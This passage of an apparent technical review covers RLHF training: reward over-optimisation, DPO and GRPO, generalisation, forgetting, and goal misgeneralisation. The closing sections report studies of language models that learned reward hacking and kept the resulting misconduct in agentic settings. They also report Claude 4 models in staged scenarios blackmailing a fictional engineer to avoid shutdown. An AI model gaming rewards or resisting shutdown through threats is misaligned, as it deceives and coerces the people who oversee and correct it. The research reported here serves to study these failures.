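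Gao and colleagues' law for PPO gives an idealised estimate of how much repeated rounds could help. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Suppose also that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The first term on the right is the gain from a single round, so the extra gain is βd ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.5 with a gold reward of about 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 3.0, and in four rounds 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount but also doubles the number of times people have to label answers.

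The same calculation puts the peak k times further away, so gold reward still falls eventually. The formula can't hold for very large k, because it would predict unlimited reward from many tiny rounds, and the law is unreliable at short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive at high KL. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

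The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Part of this benefit came from having more data. But using only the newest comparisons also improved considerably on the first round, so fresh data helped even when the amount stayed the same. The gains may be larger than one would get in a real project, because each round covered only 1,000 instructions. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance.

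Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. Over-optimised policies usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model, because their answers had become less varied and the new reward model had a narrower range to score. In the third and fourth rounds, these policies' average gold reward never rose above zero. Starting from a weighted average of the last policy and its own starting point helped, but the worst runs still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping is especially important for developers who do not restart from the supervised model, since stopping late in one round damages every later round.

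### Direct preference optimisation

DPO takes the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

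Training then works on a fixed set of comparisons, without the policy having to generate any answers. A small β still allows a large drift. For the policy to predict that people prefer the winner 90% of the time, the bracket must equal 2.2. This requires multiplying the winner's odds against the loser by 9 at β = 1, and by about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two closely related algorithms on Reddit summaries, using policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With loose KL settings, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. With win rate in place of gold reward, Gao and colleagues' PPO law fitted the results well, although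 a parabola in d fitted them about equally well.

The decline was hard to detect from the methods' own training statistics. For a given model size, the win rate had no clear relationship with the loss or with how accurately the policy's implied rewards ranked the comparisons. DPO therefore needs an outside evaluation to decide when to stop, as PPO does.

The mechanism differs because there is no separate reward model whose errors could misdirect training. The comparisons cover so few of the possible answers that many policies fit them equally well, including some that mostly produce answers nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the comparison less likely.

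*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* explains why DPO's built-in restraint doesn't prevent this. Let ρ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the winner than that of the loser. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) E[ρ] + (β²/8) E[ρ²]

The middle term pushes the two answers apart, and the last term restrains that push. If the compared answers come from the current policy, the last term has the same effect as a KL penalty. Ordinary DPO takes the answers from a fixed dataset, so the restraint weakens as the policy moves away from that dataset. The proposed fix gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write, and it helped most when β was small.

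The same paper cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that sampled from the current policy also over-optimised, but their performance declined less than that of methods that used a fixed dataset. On this evidence, switching from PPO to ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed dataset, may make over-optimisation worse.

### REINFORCE and GRPO

REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It samples an answer and changes its log-probability in proportion to r(x, y) − b, where b is a baseline, so answers that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. Versions for language models often use the average score of other answers to the same prompt as the baseline, so they need no value network.

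GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline and divides each score's difference from that baseline by the group's standard deviation. The leave-one-out form of REINFORCE uses the average of the other answers' scores as the baseline for each answer. If four answers to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are about 0.67 for the good answers and −0.67 for the bad ones in leave-one-out REINFORCE, compared with 1 and −1 in GRPO.

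GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can cause trouble with an imperfect reward model. Scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 lead to almost the same advantages as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the update may mostly follow noise in the reward model.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, proxy and gold reward diverged under both GRPO and PPO as KL grew. Gold reward peaked slightly higher and later under GRPO, at 39 nats instead of 27. Removing the value network therefore delayed the stopping point, but stopping was still necessary.

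### Verifiable rewards without a KL penalty

Scoring with unit tests or known answers leaves fewer errors to exploit than scoring with a learned reward model. This weakens the main argument for a KL penalty. The penalty also requires keeping a reference policy in memory, which takes a lot of space, and it grows with the length of the answer. A drift of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 4,000-token solution, and a model that is learning to reason at length may need to drift that far. Two open training recipes from 2025, Hu and colleagues' Open-Reasoner-Zero and Yu and colleagues' DAPO, left the penalty out.

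Longer training can still do harm when the reward is correct, through overfitting rather than over-optimisation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data, sampling eight solutions per problem. For the first five passes, the model improved on both the training problems and new ones. After that, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while on new problems it stayed at about 72%.

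The model also became worse at finding a solution in many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On two harder benchmarks, the average success rate for a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes. The success rate for 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

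Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled solutions is correct, the estimate of p, the chance that a sample is correct, is 1/8, and Pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise Pass@256, but it still favours the solutions the model samples most often. A correct method that the model uses 5% of the time will be missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight, and in those groups training will reinforce only other methods.

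Their estimate is too optimistic for problems that the model solves by luck. If each sample has a 0.2% chance of being correct, Pass@256 is only 40%, yet about one in 60 groups of eight samples will contain a correct solution. But an experiment supports the general explanation. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Developers can therefore stop training on individual problems instead of ending the whole run.

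The right time to stop also depends on how people will use the model. The last 15 passes were mostly wasted computing time for a product that gives one answer, but they made the model worse for a system that generates hundreds of solutions and checks each one.

Verifiable rewards can also be wrong, as the loopholes in Deng and colleagues' programming tasks showed. When a verifiable reward is wrong, training for too long carries the same risk as it does with a reward model.

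### How much of the problem belongs to PPO

Over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the same for every algorithm that maximises the penalised reward, so changing the algorithm does not fix a bad reward. Experiments support this, since quality also rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling, GRPO and DPO. All of these methods rely on a limited set of human comparisons to judge answers unlike the ones compared.

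PPO causes other failures, such as the drop in programming ability despite a correct reward. Better tuning or a simpler algorithm can prevent these. The algorithm also affects how quickly a policy reaches its peak and how sharply it declines afterwards, so a stopping point chosen for PPO may not suit GRPO or DPO.

A better reward model can raise peak quality and reduce the harm from stopping late. But most of the remedies add settings, such as the size of the variance penalty or the weight of the shared expert, which the researchers generally compared using gold scores. A developer who can measure quality well enough to tune these settings could also use that measure to choose a checkpoint. Without such a measure, it is hard to know whether the remedy has worked.

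## How RLHF policies perform on new kinds of input

Better reward models and well-timed stopping improve a policy's answers to the kinds of prompt used in training, but users also send other kinds. A model trained to summarise forum posts may have to summarise a news article or a contract, and if the brittleness claim is right, it will do this badly.

Researchers measure brittleness in two ways, and the two can disagree. One is absolute performance on unfamiliar inputs. The other is the generalisation gap:

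gap = performance on familiar inputs − performance on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose judges prefer model A's answers to a reference 60% of the time on familiar prompts and 40% on unfamiliar ones, while model B scores 30% and 20%. B has the smaller gap, but A is the better choice for a user because it gives better answers to both kinds of prompt. The gap matters more to a developer, who wants to know how much a test on familiar prompts overstates performance on unfamiliar ones.

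New prompts of a familiar kind are an easier case. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on a policy's shortfall on new prompts. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so quadrupling the prompts roughly halves it. The proof assumes that the true reward is known and has a simple linear form. It also assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so it offers no guarantee for prompts from elsewhere.

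### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2024) reports the most direct test of RLHF itself. It compares three versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B trained to summarise Reddit posts: SFT alone, SFT followed by PPO with β = 0.05, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Each version then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written reference.

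All three versions had lower win rates on news than on Reddit posts. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both, followed by PPO and then SFT. The drop, or generalisation gap, was similar for all three, so PPO kept its lead over SFT on news.

The drop is hard to interpret because the references changed along with the inputs. The Reddit references were users' summaries of their own posts, while the news references came with the articles. The news references are not very good; Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference. Different references would have given a different drop, though the change would have affected all three versions.

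PPO's lead on news also depends on GPT-4's judgement. To check this, Kirk and colleagues had people compare summaries of 25 articles with the references. People preferred the PPO and SFT summaries to the references equally often, 30% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 24% for PPO and 8% for SFT. With only 25 articles, each human figure has a standard error of up to 9 points, so the comparison is too imprecise to confirm the lead or rule it out.

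Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project provides stronger evidence from human ratings. Annotators rated news summaries on a seven-point scale, and the policies trained with human feedback on Reddit posts scored significantly higher than models trained on those posts with supervised learning alone. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long.

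Stiennon and colleagues concluded that models trained with human feedback "generalize much better to new domains than supervised models". This claim is about absolute performance, so it does not conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that the gaps were similar. Summarizing news is also an easy test, since a model can do well by copying an article's opening sentences.

### Harder instructions

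Kirk and colleagues' second experiment used models that answer general instructions, also based on LLaMA 7B, from a public project called AlpacaFarm. They tested these models on three sets of instructions:

1. New instructions generated in the same way as the training set.
2. AlpacaEval, a mixture of prompts from public instruction and chat datasets.
3. Sequential Instructions, which put several related steps into one prompt, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

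PPO did better than SFT on all three sets, and here it also beat best-of-16. The generalisation gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval. PPO's gap was clearly smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift.

The result for AlpacaEval depended on the measure. When GPT-4 compared the models directly with each other instead of with a reference, PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, and best-of-16's rose by about as much. By this measure both methods generalised slightly better than SFT, although the generalisation gaps measured against the reference did not differ. Kirk and colleagues describe their results on generalisation itself as mixed, with PPO similar to SFT or slightly worse under the easier shifts.

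RLHF may help most when the distribution shift is large, which would explain why RLHF models do well with real users, but the evidence for this comes from a single test set. PPO-trained models also tend to write longer answers, which are more likely to cover every step of a multi-step instruction. Some of PPO's advantage on Sequential Instructions may therefore come from length.

Kirk and colleagues also ran experiments on OPT, another family of open models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data in three ways. In one split, they trained on shorter posts and tested on longer ones, and in another, they trained on a relationships forum and tested on all the others. At the largest size, best-of-n again performed best, followed by PPO and then SFT. PPO's gap tended to shrink as the models grew. A reward model trained on the whole dataset scored the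 outputs, so it may have shared some errors with the reward models used in training.

### Less varied answers

PPO's better summaries came with a large loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. One measure counts distinct sequences of up to five words. Another converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, and computes

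diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors

which is zero if all the summaries mean the same thing. They also took one summary from each of many posts and measured how much those differed, to see whether the policy wrote in the same way whatever the input. For the largest OPT models, the results were:

| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, PPO | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, PPO |
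|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

This PPO policy wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues found somewhat less variety across posts with LLaMA 7B and the smaller OPT models, and call this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes answers to different inputs more alike. The table suggests that this effect is much weaker than the loss of variety for a single input, and may be absent in some models.

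RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, and a stronger KL penalty reduced it further. Kirk and colleagues tried penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and the higher ones also gave generally worse summaries. A small β can let the optimal policy favour a few answers, but a large β should keep it close to the SFT model, whose summaries are more varied. The runs with a large β therefore probably did not reach the optimal policy. The result may also be specific to this set-up, because the policy and value network shared most of their weights, which can damage the policy early in training.

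Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work badly on long answers. They suggest considering SFT for tasks that need variety, such as writing stories or generating many candidates to filter.

### Reward-model accuracy on new inputs

The policy does not use the reward model after training, so the two can generalise differently. If a reward model scores legal advice inaccurately, its errors have no further effect on a finished chatbot, but they would distort a new PPO run on legal questions. Best-of-n sampling is more vulnerable to such errors because it uses the reward model to select a response to every user prompt.

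Kirk and colleagues' reward model agreed with annotators on 75.8% of comparisons between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of comparisons between news summaries. The annotators also agreed with one another less often on news, about 66% of the time compared with 70%. A simple model shows how much this matters. If each annotator independently picks the better summary with probability q, two annotators agree with probability

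agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and a perfect reward model would match an annotator's choice with probability q. An agreement rate of 70% gives q = 82%, and 66% gives q = 78%. The best possible accuracy therefore falls by a little over 3 points, which accounts for most of the reward model's drop of 4.2. The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard.

The best-of-16 results also suggest that the reward model worked well on news. If it had become much worse at choosing summaries, best-of-16 should have lost more performance than the SFT model it sampled from, but both lost the same amount. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, also trained only on Reddit, matched annotators' preferences in 66.5% of news comparisons, and their smaller one did so in 62.4%. Annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

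Unfamiliar answers may be harder for a reward model than unfamiliar prompts. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with annotators on only about 62% of comparisons between summaries from policies trained with human feedback, although such summaries may also be closer in quality. If this holds generally, a reward model that works on new subjects may still fail on a familiar subject late in a PPO run, when the policy's answers have become unfamiliar.

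The rewards implied by a DPO policy generalize less well to new kinds of input than an ordinary reward model does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, then used the DPO policies' implied rewards to rank answers. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training data. Both got worse on data from other sources, but the ordinary reward model did better in over 90% of those tests. The implied rewards were about 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

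This difference also affected the policies. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either the ordinary reward model or the implied rewards to label the new answers. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implied rewards.

A change of annotators is another kind of distribution shift. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested its effect on reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. They divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of annotators in the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

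### Lost skills and neglected prompts

The best-known evidence that RLHF damages a model also comes from InstructGPT. PPO made GPT-3 much better at following customers' instructions but worse on public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax.

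The KL penalty did not prevent these losses, perhaps because the software measured it only on customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to add a term for ordinary text to the penalised objective J:

J(π) + γ E[log π(text)]

The average here is over passages from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets the term's weight. The term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Adding it greatly reduced the drops in benchmark performance, and annotators liked the resulting model's answers about as much as before.

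The alignment tax is a form of forgetting in which pretraining skills decay while the model learns something else. A model might also fail to apply what it has just learned to new material, but the evidence on InstructGPT is more favourable here. More than 96% of its training data was in English and very little concerned code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues report this from informal probing and did not measure how often it worked.

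Models trained with supervised learning, like those trained with RLHF, do best on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic tasks, and tested the resulting models on customers' prompts. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in the academic collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

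PPO can also fail to improve responses to some training prompts, because it maximises the average reward. Suppose that 80% of training prompts are easy and 20% are hard. One policy gains 2 points of reward on the easy prompts and nothing on the hard ones, for an average gain of 1.6. Another gains 1.5 points on both. PPO favours the first policy, but if new users send 20% easy prompts and 80% hard ones, the first policy's average gain falls to 0.4, while the second's remains 1.5.

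In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. During training, a classifier sorted the data into two groups whose rewards differed as much as possible. Reward rose quickly but fluctuated widely on the easier group, and rose slowly and steadily on the harder one. After PPO, a few answers had very high rewards, but most scored lower than under their alternative method.

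One alternative to plain PPO uses a classifier to split the data into groups, then penalises differences in reward between them and relaxes the KL penalty on the harder group. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred plain PPO's summaries to the new method's in 32.2% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figure fell to 12.8%. This suggests that plain PPO's gains transferred less well, but that version of PPO had no KL penalty, so it was easy to beat. The classifier was also designed to find the largest difference in reward it could, so it was bound to find some.

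### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

A much stronger claim in favour of reinforcement learning became popular in 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

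Training started from a model that had already had some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward, so training used no human preferences or reward model. The table gives success under the changed rules, per game for the card game and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
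| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO helped in every case, by 3 to 11 points. Most of the contrast comes from the collapse of SFT, especially in navigation, so any explanation has to account for it. Chu and colleagues found that PPO still needed SFT first, to give the model a stable output format.

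Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the collapse to training prompts that never varied. If every example says that a king counts as 10, training doesn't teach the model to use that part of the prompt. They tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In one test, the prompt told the model to use numbers for the four directions, but the software still accepted only the original "up", "down", "left" and "right". The SFT models did about as well in this test as on the familiar task, so they had kept their skill and were ignoring the new instruction.

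Varying the instructions during SFT largely solved the problem. For Sokoban, Lin, Sang and colleagues replaced the four direction words with random words in each example and defined them in the prompt. The models then handled unseen commands well, and their success in the fake test collapsed, as it should. For harder puzzles, the models also needed examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat GRPO on these tasks. But the worked examples came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the result shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, and is weaker evidence that SFT could have worked as well without it.

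The length of SFT matters too. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with PPO and tested many SFT checkpoints under the changed rules. Accuracy peaked early, at about checkpoint 140, and then declined, even though loss and accuracy on the familiar rules kept improving. PPO recovered some of the accuracy lost during later SFT but generally did not exceed the early peak. On this account, Chu and colleagues compared PPO with an SFT model that had trained for too long.

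Early stopping therefore matters before RLHF begins as well as during it. The training chart again does not show when performance peaks, because the loss on familiar data keeps falling after the peak. Jin and colleagues found the peak by testing every checkpoint on the changed rules, and a developer would need a similar test on unfamiliar inputs.

In the card game, PPO could repair the damage only if it started from a checkpoint between 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40–80% of familiar problems. PPO has little to learn from when almost all sampled answers fail or almost all succeed, because the rewards hardly differ.

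Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern on public benchmarks after training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's average score on benchmarks unlike the training data fell from 55.3 at the best SFT checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, then recovered to 54.6 after reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO.

A third reply concerns the amount and source of SFT data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons often give SFT one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning samples eight. They trained the same Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse than GRPO. SFT almost matched GRPO when it received as many correct solutions as GRPO had sampled, about 39,000, and matched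 it when it received all 138,000 solutions, including the wrong ones.

The best SFT result, which beat GRPO's, came from training on a mix of 90% solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods that small datasets lack. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, also focuses on the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

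Answer format probably affected some of the scores in Hou and colleagues' tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the GRPO model scored 45.7%, while the model fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher, so the grading software presumably failed to find an answer in most responses. This failure still matters to users, but it does not mean that the model had lost its knowledge.

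### Staying close to the original model

One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. As the GRPO models got better at the new task, their scores on those benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models that did equally well on the new task forgot much more. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so something else kept those models close to the original.

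Suppose the original model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. A policy that never fails but keeps the same ratio of A to B uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.69 nats. SFT trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations, whichever method they use. If they all use B, the resulting policy is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is 2.3 nats. On-policy training samples A more often than B and so reinforces it more often, which tends to keep the policy near the 80/20 policy.

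The R² of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting, mentioned earlier, came from a small image classifier. In the language models it was 0.71. For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. Like the replies to Chu and colleagues, these results show that the answers a model trains on matter more than the algorithm.

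### From verifiable rewards to human feedback

Most of this dispute concerns rewards from a program that checks answers, and only part of it applies to RLHF. The argument about on-policy training should apply, since PPO also learns from the policy's own samples. But a correct-or-incorrect reward has a maximum. Once every sampled answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. A reward model's score usually has no maximum, so the policy can keep drifting, as far as 250 nats in Stiennon and colleagues' most extreme case. How much it forgets should therefore depend heavily on the KL penalty and on when training stops. InstructGPT got worse on public benchmarks, which shows that on-policy training alone does not prevent forgetting.

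A checking program still scores unusual solutions correctly, but a reward model may not. PPO can therefore learn a general rule in the card game, while in chat it may learn a habit, such as answering in lists, and carry it over to new prompts.

The criticism of SFT baselines applies to RLHF as well. In Kirk and colleagues' Reddit experiment, SFT made one pass over about 117,000 human-written summaries. The model then generated 192,000 more during PPO, and the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford the fairer test of giving SFT an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Both papers provide good evidence that adding RLHF to the usual SFT stage improves answers to unfamiliar inputs, but neither shows that SFT with equally good data would have done worse.

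Hou and colleagues' remedy also has a drawback when there is no answer key. A model fine-tuned on a PPO policy's answers would copy whatever faults the reward model had encouraged.

Kirk and colleagues mention another possible advantage of RLHF, a hypothesis from Goldberg that they note still needs testing. Demonstrations can train a model to state facts it does not know, which may teach it to make things up, whereas RLHF uses answers the model produced itself. This advantage would matter most for factual questions, which neither the card game nor the navigation task covers.

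Nearly all of these comparisons measure skill. A policy can solve unfamiliar problems well and still fail to behave as it was trained to in an unfamiliar setting, for example by no longer refusing harmful requests.

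## Whether trained behaviour holds in new contexts

A model trained to behave well in conversation could fail in two ways when given control of a user's files. It could use the tools too badly to get anything working, which is a loss of skill, or it could use them well but delete files without asking, which is a loss of the conduct its developers wanted. A benchmark that only counts completed tasks would detect the first failure but might record the second as a success.

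In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the loss of conduct goal misgeneralisation. The policy stays competent in an unfamiliar setting but earns little reward because it pursues a different goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

### The coin at the end of the level

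Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used PPO to train small neural networks to play it. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

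The training reward could not tell the two goals apart. Let R_coin be the actual reward and R_end a hypothetical reward for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels an agent earns both at the same moment, so

E[R_coin] = E[R_end]

for every possible policy. PPO learns only from the rewards of the runs it samples, so every advantage and every update would have been the same under either reward. Which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to pick up, and running right seems to be easier than looking for a coin. The reward itself was correct, so a more accurate reward would not have helped.

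Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. On that mixture, an agent that ignores the coin but hits it by accident half the time would lose only about 1% of its reward, so even a slight difference in reward can be enough to change what agents learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in a maze game with the target placed near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on its location until the range of positions was quite large. The amount of variety needed is therefore hard to predict.

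This kind of failure can also look like partial success. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained for 200 million steps, collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

PPO's policy and value network learned different goals. The value network's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the area where the value estimates were highest.

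Goals can also survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents with PPO, most in two stages with a different target object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, mostly unlike the targets. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained in two stages still favoured the colour or shape of their first target, even when the second stage never rewarded it.

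In language models, a behaviour learned before RLHF might likewise persist in settings that the RLHF data does not cover. The maze agents show that this can happen under PPO, but they are much simpler than language models and were trained without a reward model or KL penalty.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct with tools

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025), reports a case in language models. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which describes the main results, the models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a realistic production setting, and their misconduct spread to other situations. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

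Anthropic's researchers then applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. The misconduct disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over several steps, often with tools. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

The 70% figure is the highest among the agentic tests, not an average. The models had learned to cheat before the RLHF stage began, so RLHF had to remove an existing fault. The study shows that chat-based RLHF can leave misconduct in place in contexts its prompts do not cover. It does not show that RLHF causes such misconduct, or how common misconduct is in models that never learned to cheat.

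One remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits the unwanted behaviour, for example by saying that reward hacking is acceptable on this task. The model can then learn the hack without also learning to defy its instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same instruction when sampling answers and when training on them, then tested the models without it. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded episodes with the instruction added afterwards did not prevent the misconduct, especially in agentic tests.

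Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden faults after supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code data.

Training on good chat after the insecure code left much less misalignment than mixing the two. After 10,000 chat examples, 0.41% of answers were misaligned under the coding instruction. Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they used that prompt again in testing, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's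 answers. Training a model on its own output seems to help, as it did with forgetting, but some misalignment remains.

### Models that nobody had trained to misbehave

In staged scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether faulty rewards or other parts of training had encouraged this. They concluded that the main cause was that training in good conduct had not adequately covered such situations. Most of it had used ordinary chat-based RLHF data without any tool use, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but not for agents.

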